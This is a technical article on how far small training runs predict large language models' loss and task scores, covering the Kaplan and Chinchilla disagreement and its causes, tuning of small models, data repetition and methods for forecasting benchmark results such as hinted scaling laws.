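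Delphi's error can be roughly converted into compute by assuming that its loss was about 2.25, the level that Marin forecast for its mixture-of-experts model at the same compute. With Hoffmann and colleagues' loss floor of 1.69 and an exponent of −0.15, a 0.2% error in loss is equivalent to about 5% of the training compute. With a floor of 2.0, it is equivalent to about 12%. Microsoft AI describes designs with efficiency gains of 0.94 and 1.03 as near the baseline, so a 5% error is small by that standard, but a 12% error could change which of two designs looks better.

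In the particle-physics series, the same percentage error in loss can correspond to a quite different error in model size. The largest model had 397 million parameters, and its loss was 0.22% higher than forecast. The fitted formula predicts that loss for a model with about 290 million parameters trained on the same jets, which is about a quarter fewer parameters and a quarter less compute. The smallest of the five models had 16 million parameters and did about as well as the formula predicts for 10 million.

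These shortfalls are large because the models were already much bigger than the formula recommends for that amount of data. Extra parameters barely lowered the loss, so a tiny gap in loss corresponds to a large gap in model size. Measured in training jets instead, the largest model's shortfall is less than 4%. Anyone judging a forecast error in terms of compute therefore has to say whether the extra compute would go into a larger model or more data.

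### One run at the largest size

Even a perfect curve can mispredict a large run's loss, because the run may by chance turn out unusually well or badly. To measure how much chance matters at that size, developers have to repeat the run, which is their most expensive one.

In the particle-physics experiment, Uslu and colleagues tried several learning rates and up to three random seeds for each small model and kept the run with the lowest loss, but they trained each large model only once. Choosing the luckiest small runs tends to make a forecast too low. Three of the five forecasts were too low, though one of them by only 0.02%.

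Delphi may allow a better check because Marin's model card mentions repeats of the held-out runs, but it doesn't give the number of repeats at each size or how much their losses vary. If two seeds typically differ by 0.2%, a forecast within 0.2% is as good as any forecast could be. If they differ by only 0.02%, most of a 0.2% error comes from the curve.

One close prediction is also weak evidence that a method is reliable. Suppose a method's errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1%. Its prediction will be within 0.2% of the actual loss about one time in six. Delphi's result makes it unlikely that Marin's method usually misses by 5 or 10%, but it can't show that an error of 0.2% is typical.

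A forecast with a stated range would be easier to judge, but developers can't rely on the usual method of calculating one. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that standard confidence intervals are too narrow at compute levels beyond the fitted runs. The calculation assumes that the curve has the right shape and that the errors around it follow a bell curve, and both assumptions tend to fail when extrapolating. They demonstrated the problem in a simulation based on data like Pythia's, a public family of language models.

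Testing even a well-calculated 90% range takes many outcomes, since about nine in ten should fall inside it. Ten more runs the size of Delphi's largest would take about 10²⁴ FLOPs. By the 6*ND* formula, that is roughly a sixth of the compute that Microsoft AI used for the main training phase of MAI-Base-1. A large company could therefore find enough compute to measure how much luck affects a model of Delphi's size, but doing the same for its own best model would mean training that model ten more times.

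## When have small runs misjudged larger ones on loss?

The best-known failure was a misjudgment of how to divide training compute between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on. In 2020, researchers used small models to estimate the best division, and several companies then built very large models that roughly followed it. Two years later, a study with larger pilot models found that those companies could have trained better models with the same compute.

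### Too many parameters, too little text

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues, whose pilot models had up to 16 billion parameters, found that model size and the amount of training text should grow together.

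| Study | Best number of parameters | Best number of tokens | With 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | grows as *C*^0.73 | grows as *C*^0.27 | 155 times the parameters, 6.5 times the tokens |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | grows as *C*^0.50 | grows as *C*^0.50 | 32 times the parameters, 32 times the tokens |

The second row comes from the first of Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods. The other two gave exponents of 0.49 and 0.46 for parameters.

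To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla predicted text better on every part of the Pile, a public collection of documents. The researchers warned that Chinchilla's larger training set might have included some of the test text, so they gave more weight to other tests. On one of these, a set of exam questions, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

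Like Gopher, most of the largest models of its time had trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. To show roughly how much compute this wasted, the last column below estimates how much a well-balanced model would have needed to reach the same loss. The estimates use the loss formula that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted to DeepMind's data.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute needed, as a share of the compute used |
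|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | About 60% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | About 50% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | About 35% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | About 100% |

These shares are calculated as if every model used DeepMind's text and recipe, so they are least reliable for the two models from other companies. They also leave out the computation needed to run the models after training, which is greater per word for an oversized model.

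Two of Kaplan and colleagues' own equations contradicted each other at large scales, a warning that their predictions could fail there. One predicted loss from compute, and the other gave the lowest loss possible with a given amount of text. Their recommended amount of text grew so slowly with compute that the predicted loss eventually fell below that minimum. They estimated that this would happen at roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOPs, give or take a factor of ten. They described that point as many orders of magnitude away and suggested that it might mark the best performance transformers could reach. Developers were soon training models within the estimated range, including Gopher, which took about 6 × 10²³ FLOPs.

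### Why the first study went wrong

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' result and then corrected the method one step at a time. The table gives the results on one collection of web text. The exponent shows how quickly the best number of parameters grows with compute.

| Method | Exponent | Best tokens per parameter, over the budgets tested |
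|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Also count the output layer's compute | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Also match learning rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the training algorithm for each size, without decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The output layer turns a model's internal signals into a score for every possible token. Kaplan and colleagues left it out when they counted compute. It accounts for about 10% of the total in the larger models but about 90% in the smallest, so the omission distorted the trend. For example, if the best model size rises tenfold when compute rises 100-fold, the exponent is 0.5. Leaving out four-fifths of the smaller model and none of the larger one would make size appear to rise 50-fold and compute 500-fold, giving an exponent of 0.63.

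The warm-up is an opening stretch of training in which the learning rate rises gradually. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Many small models should have finished training by then or soon after. They had to train longer to get past the warm-up, so small models seemed to need a lot of text and larger ones only a little more.

They also processed about 524,000 tokens at each training step, whatever the model's size, so a small compute budget allowed only a few hundred parameter updates. Porian and colleagues used smaller batches for smaller models and retuned the learning rate and a setting that smooths the algorithm's adjustments.

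Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted. Kaplan and colleagues had also left out the embedding parameters, which represent each token as a list of numbers. Pearce and Song estimate that embeddings make up half the parameters in a model with about 10 million others, but far less than 1% in a model the size of GPT-3. They trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters, and analysed the same runs twice. Counting every parameter gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74.

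The two papers weigh the causes of the error differently, partly because they start from different exponents. Pearce and Song set out to explain the exponent of 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues published, which already included a correction for batch size. Porian and colleagues started from the uncorrected exponent of 0.88, so they had a larger discrepancy to explain.

Both papers reject the explanation offered by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who thought Kaplan's group had erred by not matching the decline in the learning rate to the length of each run. Porian and colleagues found that matching it lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and a similar change raised it slightly in Pearce and Song's tiny models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still attributes the error to extrapolation from the early part of unfinished runs, but the experiments suggest that this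 was a minor cause at most.

When Porian and colleagues reproduced the faulty result, their data fitted a straight line almost perfectly, with an *R*² of 0.999, and the 95% range for the exponent was 0.82 to 0.85. Running more models by the original method would have narrowed that range around the wrong answer without exposing the problem. Porian and colleagues corrected the result with different small runs. None of their models had more than 901 million parameters, so Kaplan's group could have found roughly the right answer without training anything larger than it did.

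### A mistake in the correction

Hoffmann and colleagues also made a less serious error. Their third method, which fitted the formula for *L*(*N*, *D*), implied that a model with Chinchilla's compute budget should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, while their other two methods implied about 20. They noticed that the third method favoured smaller models and thought a real curve in the data was the reason.

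The real cause was that DeepMind's program stopped searching for the constants too early. It averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made them too small to keep the search going. The same mistake affected the uncertainty estimate, where the search barely moved from its starting values, producing a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the parameter exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected estimate is 0.513, with a standard error of about 0.02. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 also raises the predicted loss from limited data by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

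The mistake did little harm because Hoffmann and colleagues chose a size for Chinchilla at the upper end of the 40 to 70 billion parameters their methods suggested. More training runs would not have revealed it, since the same fitting program would have stopped early on those results too. Besiroglu and colleagues found the mistake without training any models, using 240 losses they read from the colours in a published chart.

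### Small models that nobody tuned properly

Porian and colleagues corrected faults in the warm-up, batch size and learning rate, which lowered the loss of small models considerably but barely improved the larger ones. A curve fitted to the uncorrected results is too steep, because it treats the extra loss from the small models' poor tuning as an effect of their size.

Lourie and colleagues argue that too little hyperparameter tuning is the main reason small experiments mislead. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, varying how many hyperparameter combinations they tried at each size. With 4 combinations, they could see no scaling law. With 16, the results were too noisy for a reliable fit, and with 64, a law appeared but extrapolated poorly. They got an accurate law only when they tried 256.

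Good settings are rarer in small models, which helps explain this. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random combinations therefore has a 72% chance of missing all the good ones at the smaller size and a 27% chance at the larger. With 16 combinations, the chances fall to 27% and less than 1%.

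Lourie and colleagues also estimate how many hyperparameters effectively matter at each size, a number they call γ. It falls towards one as models grow. When researchers try *M* random combinations, the gap between the best result they find and the best possible one shrinks roughly as

gap ∝ *M*^(−2/γ)

Trying four times as many combinations halves the gap if γ is 4 and cuts it to a sixteenth if γ is 1. Small models therefore need a far longer search, but each run uses little enough compute to make that feasible. If training text grows in proportion to model size, 256 runs at each of the four sizes used for fitting would take about a third as much compute as a single run of a billion-parameter model.

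*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law research, is more pessimistic. According to Lourie and colleagues, it found that many published laws were hard to reproduce and that those based on models with 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable. This is compatible with the more optimistic finding, because the survey describes what researchers have done. If most of them tried only a few combinations, their small models would have given unreliable laws even though better-tuned ones might not.

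Porian and colleagues' results support Lourie and colleagues' explanation, since tuning each model size separately brought the exponent into line with DeepMind's. But Lourie and colleagues tested their laws only up to 268 million parameters, which is about eight times the largest size in the fit and far smaller than a commercial model. Their work shows that tiny models follow a law, but it doesn't establish that the law holds for a model a thousand times larger. Even well-tuned small models also give a poor estimate of the loss floor.

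More small runs of the same kind do help with this failure. Researchers can also check whether they have done enough runs, because the losses from a random search should follow a known statistical pattern near the best settings. If they don't, the search has probably missed those settings.

### Large runs that become unstable

Some training runs become unstable only at large sizes, as happened with Marin's 32-billion-parameter model. A curve fitted to smooth small runs can't predict this instability because the small runs showed nothing like it.

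In *Small-scale Proxies for Large-scale Transformer Training Instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) examined two faults that developers had met in large models. In both, internal scores drift towards extreme values. Raising the learning rate produced the same faults in small models, and the remedies that worked in large models worked there too. A few small runs at high learning rates would therefore have revealed these faults, which more runs at ordinary settings would have missed. An instability with another cause might not be reproducible in small models.

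How a design responds to tuning in small models can also warn of problems in larger ones. Lourie and colleagues compared two normalisation designs. The older one, which normalises after each layer's output has joined the main signal, made training delicate. Researchers took nearly three years to settle on the newer one, partly because it helps most in deep models, which cost more to test. Lourie and colleagues tried more than 500 combinations of settings for the older design at both 4 million and 34 million parameters, and 128 at 134 million. As models with the newer design grew, their results gathered around the best loss, while many of the older design's results stayed clustered around a worse one, which is a reason to expect trouble in a larger model.

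### The wrong formula

A forecast from well-tuned, stable runs can still fail because its formula has the wrong form. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula adds a term for limited model size to a term for limited data, so it implies that doubling the training data lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one.

*Skaling*, which Meta researchers published in August 2026, shows that the two interact. Extra text generally helps a larger model more. The paper's formula allows for this with one more constant, *k*:

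*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + (*A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β)^*k*

When *k* is 1, the new formula is the same as Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. The researchers compared the two on a new collection of 134 runs, none above 10²¹ FLOPs, and then on three larger models trained with about 10²² FLOPs each. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula fitted well inside the tested range, with an *R*² of 0.992, but its average error on the larger models was 5.2%, compared with 0.7% for the new formula. However, this comparison included only three larger models, and in an older collection the new formula barely improved predictions far beyond the fitted range when both formulas used all the available pilot runs.

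The older collection comes from *Predictable Scale*, in which Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained about 1,000 models and proposed a more flexible formula. On six test models with up to 25 billion parameters, they reported an average error of 0.5%, compared with 2.7% for Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. But when the Meta researchers refitted both formulas and tested them on seven large runs from the collection, the errors were almost equal, at about 2.4% and 2.5%. Bryant and Liu (2026) say in *Practical Scaling Laws* that they reproduced the advantage Li and colleagues reported. Li and colleagues' formula has nine constants to estimate, so the result may depend on how researchers fit it.

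A wrong formula also leads to a bad division of compute between model size and training data. Li and colleagues conclude that 20 tokens per parameter is right only for budgets of about 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOPs and that larger budgets need more. Zhao and Ren likewise argue in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (November 2026) that the best exponent changes with scale. For the Chinchilla data, they first estimate an exponent of 0.67 from pilot runs, which is closer to Kaplan and colleagues' answer than to DeepMind's. Their corrections lower it to 0.53 and reduce by up to 76% the penalty from dividing a large budget badly.

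Hoffmann and colleagues' equal split may therefore be a good approximation over a limited range rather than a permanent rule. Developers often ignore it anyway. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to use. Qwen3-8B, for example, was trained on about 4,500 tokens per parameter.

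Additional small runs can expose a faulty formula if they use far more or far less text than usual for the model's size. The errors in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula are largest when a small model trains on a great deal of text or a large one on very little, and developers can test both cases with little compute. A hundred more runs at 20 tokens per parameter would reveal almost nothing about how size and text interact. This limitation matters less if the final model keeps the same ratio, and much more if developers train it for longer.

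Adding constants is not a safe fix by itself. Zhao and Ren point out that several different power laws look almost the same over a narrow range of sizes. A fit that includes all of them can turn a little noise in the pilot runs into a large error in the forecast.

### Text that runs out

Following DeepMind's advice also requires much more text as models grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model with a trillion parameters should train on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters on 216 trillion. Good text is limited, so developers eventually have to train on the same text again.

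Small models rarely run out of new text. A model that needs 10 billion tokens can draw them from a collection of a trillion without repeating any, while one that needs 4 trillion has to go through the whole collection four times. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula can't account for this repetition because *D* stands for both the amount of text the model trains on and the amount of that text that is new.

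Bryant and Liu separate the two. In their formula, *T* is the total number of training examples, including repeats, and *D* is the number of unique ones:

*h* = *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*T*^β + *cN*^γ/*D*^δ

*L* = *E* + (*L*₀ − *E*) × *h*/(1 + *h*)

The first two terms of *h* cover a model that is too small or has trained too briefly. The third covers memorisation, and grows when a model is large relative to its supply of unique examples. (The γ here is an exponent, not Lourie and colleagues' count of hyperparameters.) *L*₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, so the predicted loss cannot exceed it. In tests on a simple task, recognising handwritten digits from 60,000 images, loss on new images was lowest at about 250,000 parameters. Larger models did worse, which cannot happen under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.

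The older formula's forecasts are also less accurate for models trained on repeated data. When Bryant and Liu fitted it to the lower-compute runs in the original Chinchilla data and predicted the higher-compute ones, its typical error was about 2%. The error was about 9% on a public collection of language models trained on repeated text, and about 17% on small language models that Bryant and Liu trained repeatedly on simple stories. Another earlier formula, in which each repetition counts for less than the one before, had an error of about 8% on the story-trained models. Bryant and Liu's own formula gave the best forecasts in 16 of their 18 tests, but not for the higher-compute story-trained runs.

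Small runs on fresh text would not have shown the effect of repetition, no matter how many developers did, because *T* and *D* are always equal in such runs. Small runs can show it if developers shrink the collection of text along with the model, as the makers of Beam did. But the developers then have to know in advance roughly how many times the final model will train on the same text.

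## Can small models predict which tasks a large one will solve?

Developers can forecast a model's loss correctly and still not know whether it will write working code or solve a maths problem. Loss usually falls smoothly as compute grows, but the score on a particular test can stay flat for a long time, rise steeply or fall. To forecast a score, developers also have to work out how it depends on loss, and that relationship has proved less regular than the one between compute and loss.

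### Why scores are harder to forecast

Small models often can't do the task at all. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the Delphi models on some problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. Every model trained with less than 10²² FLOPs solved at most 2% of them. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that can't do the task would still score about 25% by guessing.

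Scores like these barely constrain a fitted curve. The same researchers fitted a standard curve to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. The curve predicted that the family's 32-billion-parameter model would score nearly 100%, but it scored 12%.

Scoring is also usually all-or-nothing. Suppose a model has to produce a 50-token solution and a single wrong token spoils it. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, it solves the problem with probability *p*⁵⁰:

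| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.223 | 0.001% |
| 90% | 0.105 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 0.051 | 8% |
| 97.5% | 0.025 | 28% |
| 98.75% | 0.013 | 53% |

The loss roughly halves from each row to the next. The first halving makes no visible difference on a test of a few hundred problems, while the last two each raise the score by 20 points or more. Real problems allow more than one correct solution, and a model can recover from some mistakes, but many scores still look flat and then steep for the same reason.

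A third difficulty is that two models with the same loss can have different abilities. Loss is an average, so a model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.5 has the same loss as one that gives half of them a probability of 1 and the other half 0.25. If the tokens given 0.25 are the numbers in calculations, the second model will be worse at arithmetic.

The relationship between loss and task score also depends on which text is used to measure loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on two public text collections, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, the relationship between loss and score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how an everyday scene continues, was the same for both collections. When they measured loss on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed to score much higher at a given loss.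 On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, switching from C4 to code reversed which training collection looked better.

Loss on general text is an especially poor guide when the models come from different developers. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on web text and compared the ranking with their scores on six hard tests. The average rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. They then ran solutions from strong models through each of the 18 and recorded, for example, how often the model's most likely next token matched the one in the solution. Combining such measures raised the correlation to 0.81. A model that can't finish a problem may still predict many of the right steps, which an ordinary score doesn't count.

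### Forecasting in two steps

Developers can avoid some of these problems by first forecasting the probability a model assigns to the right answer, which changes smoothly even in small models. They then estimate the score from that probability.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe both steps in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They start with task loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes the result depend less on how a model splits up text. For the first step, they fit Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for *L*(*N*, *D*) to task loss instead of ordinary loss.

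The second step converts task loss *L* into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = *b* + *a* / (1 + *e*^(−*k*(*L* − *L*₀)))

Here *b* is the score from guessing and *a* is how far the score can rise above it. *L*₀ is the loss at which accuracy changes fastest. The constant *k* sets how steep the curve is, and it is negative because accuracy rises as loss falls.

An error in the first step, predicting task loss, changes the predicted accuracy most where the curve is steepest, which is where a model is acquiring the ability. Take a four-option test with *b* = 0.25, *a* = 0.75, *k* = −10 and *L*₀ = 0.7. If the true task loss is 1.20 and the forecast is 1.23, the predicted accuracy is off by about 0.1 percentage points. If the true loss is 0.70 and the forecast is 0.73, it is off by 5.6 percentage points.

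Meta used this method for Llama 3, whose largest model has 405 billion parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta first related compute to the probability of the right answer, using models trained with up to 10²² FLOPs. The final model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, so the forecast extrapolated by a factor of 3,800. Meta then related that probability to accuracy, adding finished Llama 2 models because the small models didn't cover the higher scores. The Llama 2 models had trained on different data with a different tokenizer, so Meta was assuming that probability and accuracy were related in the same way in both families.

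The paper's forecast was for ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, and it only slightly underestimated the final score. The paper gives no figure for the error and reports no other test of the method, so it doesn't establish how well the method would have worked elsewhere.

Bhagia and colleagues tried the method on eight tests. They trained small models of four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using four training lengths for each size. Together, the 16 runs took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, about 1% of the compute for the two models they wanted to forecast, versions of OLMo 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The extrapolation factors were about 80 and 200, respectively. For the second step, they used about 1,400 checkpoints, copies of the small models saved during training.

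The table gives the error of the full two-step forecast as a percentage of the actual score:

| Test | Subject | Error for the 7-billion model | Error for the 13-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| MMLU | Exams in 57 subjects | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| HellaSwag | How a scene continues | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Social IQa | Social situations | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | General knowledge | 4.2% | 4.7% |
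| ARC-Easy | School science | 9.4% | 11.4% |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 10.6% | 7.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 16.9% | 17.5% |

The forecasts for the first four tests were within 2 points of the true score for both models. The worst forecast was for ARC-Challenge, which Meta had forecast well. Bhagia and colleagues overestimated the task loss and so predicted too low a score. Replacing task loss with ordinary loss on web text reduced the error for the smaller model from 16.9% to 1.4%, but made the MMLU forecast for the larger model worse. No single intermediate measure was best for every test, and developers have to choose one before they know the final scores.

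Researchers may be able to tell in advance which forecasts to distrust. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much a small model's task loss fluctuated over its last ten checkpoints. Tests with larger fluctuations tended to have larger forecast errors, with a correlation of 0.82. The researchers had already left out two popular tests, BoolQ and WinoGrande, because their results were noisier. A test can be noisy because it has too few questions, or because its questions are badly written or too hard for small models.

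The question format also matters. Bhagia and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to each full answer and took the most likely one as its choice. With this method, scores improve steadily even among small models. In the more familiar format, the model sees all the options and picks a letter. Models do no better than chance at this until they have several billion parameters, so small models' scores would have been almost useless for predicting a large model's.

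### GPT-4 on coding problems

OpenAI took a different route with GPT-4. HumanEval is a set of programming problems in which a model writes short Python functions and a computer checks whether they work. The pass rate for a problem is the share of the model's attempts that succeed. OpenAI assumed that the average logarithm of the pass rate would follow a power law in compute *C*:

−average of log(pass rate) = α*C*^(−*k*)

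Taking logarithms turns an uneven rise into a regular one. Suppose every problem has a pass rate of 1% and each increase in compute halves the negative logarithm of the pass rate. The pass rate then rises from 1% to 10%, then to 32%, then to 56%. A forecaster who knows the halving rule can predict each of these uneven steps.

OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training, using only information available before training began. This is one of the few registered predictions of a large model's abilities rather than its loss.

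OpenAI could forecast pass rates only for problems that every model in the fit solved at least once, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm and very low rates take a huge number of attempts to measure. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. OpenAI plots the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate, and says that predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI gives no figures for any of these errors.

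The forecast predicted how much more often GPT-4 would solve problems that small models could already solve occasionally. It left out the hardest problems, which matter most for knowing what a larger model will newly be able to do. An average of logarithms can also be far from an ordinary score. If a model solves one problem 1% of the time and another every time, its average pass rate is 50.5%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of 10%.

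OpenAI's report also describes a task on which scores had fallen as models grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. The task, hindsight neglect, came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. It tests whether a model can judge a decision by the odds at the time instead of by how it turned out. For instance, paying $10 for a 5% chance of winning $50 is a bad bet even for someone who wins, because that chance is worth only $2.50 on average.

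This failure differs from the problem of near-zero scores because the smaller models had shown a clear trend. Anyone who extended it would have predicted that GPT-4 would do even worse, and more small runs would only have made them more confident in that wrong prediction.

### How many tasks follow a trend?

Reversals like this would matter little if they were rare. To find out how common irregular scaling is, Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, which had related models' loss to their scores. They looked for a close fit to

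score = *a* × *e*^(*cx*) + *b*

where *x* is loss measured on text kept out of training. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, scaled this predictably. On the other 28, scores fell as loss improved, changed direction, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to judge.

The paper also compared that study with Magnusson and colleagues' DataDecide experiments, which used some of the same training collections and tests. Lourie and colleagues measured every model's loss on the same text, which should have made the comparison fair. On CommonsenseQA, scores in the first study changed direction as loss fell, whereas in DataDecide they followed a clean trend. The two studies differed in details such as model architecture and the number of answer options. On MMLU, scores rose in both studies, but the curves differed considerably in shape and noisiness.

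A third test, BoolQ, shows why the 39% figure shouldn't be read as a fixed property of the tasks. BoolQ seemed to have no trend in DataDecide only because those models covered too narrow a range of loss, and a trend appeared in the other study, which covered a wider range. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might likewise become predictable with better experiments. Sudden rises also count as irregular, even if they follow an S-shaped curve, because such a curve is hard to extrapolate from its flat part. The researchers say that their finding applies to current practice and that better techniques may overcome the difficulties.

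Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, are more optimistic. Their group at Apple skipped the intermediate step and related accuracy *Q* directly to compute:

−log *Q* = *A*/*C*^α

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores zero. The formula resembles OpenAI's, but it takes the logarithm of the overall score instead of averaging the logarithms for each problem. Unlike Lourie and colleagues' formula, it can also describe an S-shaped rise.

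The researchers fitted the curve to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and used it to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2.0 points across twelve tests and was below 3 points on all of them except GSM8K, where it was 5.6. They argue that the direct method is also more accurate than the two-step one, because an error in the first step can add to an error in the second.

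Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite. When they predicted accuracy directly from model size and data, their average error exceeded 30 points. But the two experiments were very different. Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated much less far and removed every run that scored within 5 points of chance, so they avoided the flat part of the curve, where forecasters most need help.

Their training data also gave them an advantage on maths, because a tenth of it was worked mathematical reasoning. Even fairly small models could therefore solve some GSM8K problems. The prediction error on GSM8K was 5.6 points, or 9.7% of the true score, which implies that the predicted models scored nearly 60%. The largest Delphi model used more than twice as much compute and scored 25.9%. The compute at which an ability becomes visible thus depends heavily on the training text, so a forecast made for one training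 recipe is of little use for another.

Another approach is to use a neural network instead of a formula. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 144 DataDecide runs, each with scores on 66 tasks, to predict how a language model's scores will develop. For a new run, the network takes the scores from the first 20% of training, along with the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens, and predicts the scores for the remaining 80%.

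The network's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve based on average loss, even though the researchers gave the curve an unfair advantage by supplying the true future loss. On MMLU, the network's error was 2.0 points and the curve's was 3.6, barely better than the 3.9 from always guessing the average score in the training data. The network also estimated its uncertainty fairly accurately, since 77.6% of the results fell inside a range meant to contain 80%.

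But Hu and colleagues solved an easier problem than predicting a large model from small ones. Their method needs the first fifth of the run it forecasts, so it could help a developer decide whether to stop a disappointing run, but not whether to start one. The network also didn't make every task predictable, since its error on BoolQ was still 5.3 points.

### Giving small models hints

Van Adrichem and colleagues tackled the near-zero scores themselves. A small model that can't solve a problem alone may manage it with help, and the amount of help it needs shows how far it is from solving the problem unaided. Their method has five steps:

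1. Choose a test that has a correct worked solution for every problem.
2. Create easier versions of the test by giving more and more help. The hint level *H* is zero for the original test.
3. Measure the small models' scores at every hint level.
4. Fit one formula to all the scores, with both compute and hint level as inputs.
5. Set *H* to zero, enter the large model's compute and read off the forecast.

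The researchers tried three kinds of hint. One shows the model the first part of the solution, and another shows the whole solution with some of the words hidden. In both cases they removed the final answer so the model couldn't copy it. The third kind uses a stronger model as a teacher. At each token, the method multiplies the teacher's scores for the possible next tokens by *H*, adds them to the small model's scores, and uses the totals to pick a token.

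The formula in the fourth step is an S-shaped curve with a floor:

accuracy = the larger of *F* and *B* + (*A* − *B*) × σ(β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃)

Here *C* is the base-10 logarithm of compute, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. *A* and *B* are the top and bottom of the curve, and *F* is the score of models that can barely do the task. The formula adds the effects of compute and hints, so a small model with a hint can stand in for a larger model without one. If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 4, raising *H* by 0.5 would have the same effect as multiplying compute by ten.

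The main test used the Delphi ladder, whose largest model was trained with 10²³ FLOPs and solved 25.9% of the GSM8K problems. Using the teacher method and only models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, the researchers predicted that score to within 3 points. A standard curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores gave a prediction that was 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10²² FLOPs only reduced the error to 12 points.

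One of the paper's figure captions describes the standard curve as overshooting instead, but it appears to refer to a different fit, which used only the three smallest models, with 5,600 times less compute than the largest. If so, the standard curve was too high when fitted to three models and too low when fitted to a few more, which is a good reason not to trust either fit.

A two-step forecast using only the Delphi models did no better. Because the second step used only near-zero scores, it predicted about zero for the large model too. Adding stronger models from other developers fixed the second step, but the 10²³-FLOP model was near the steepest part of the curve, where small errors in the first step caused large errors in the score.

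Repeating the training runs made the hinted forecast much more accurate. The researchers trained three copies of each smaller Delphi model with different random seeds and averaged their results. Over nine forecasts, each made from a different number of small models, the average error was 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 points when they used one seed per size.

To be useful for forecasting, a hint has to help a better model more than a worse one. As a check, the researchers considered giving the model the right answer some of the time. This raises scores smoothly, but it raises them equally for every model that scores zero, so it doesn't show which is closest to solving the problem, and the forecasts based on it were terrible.

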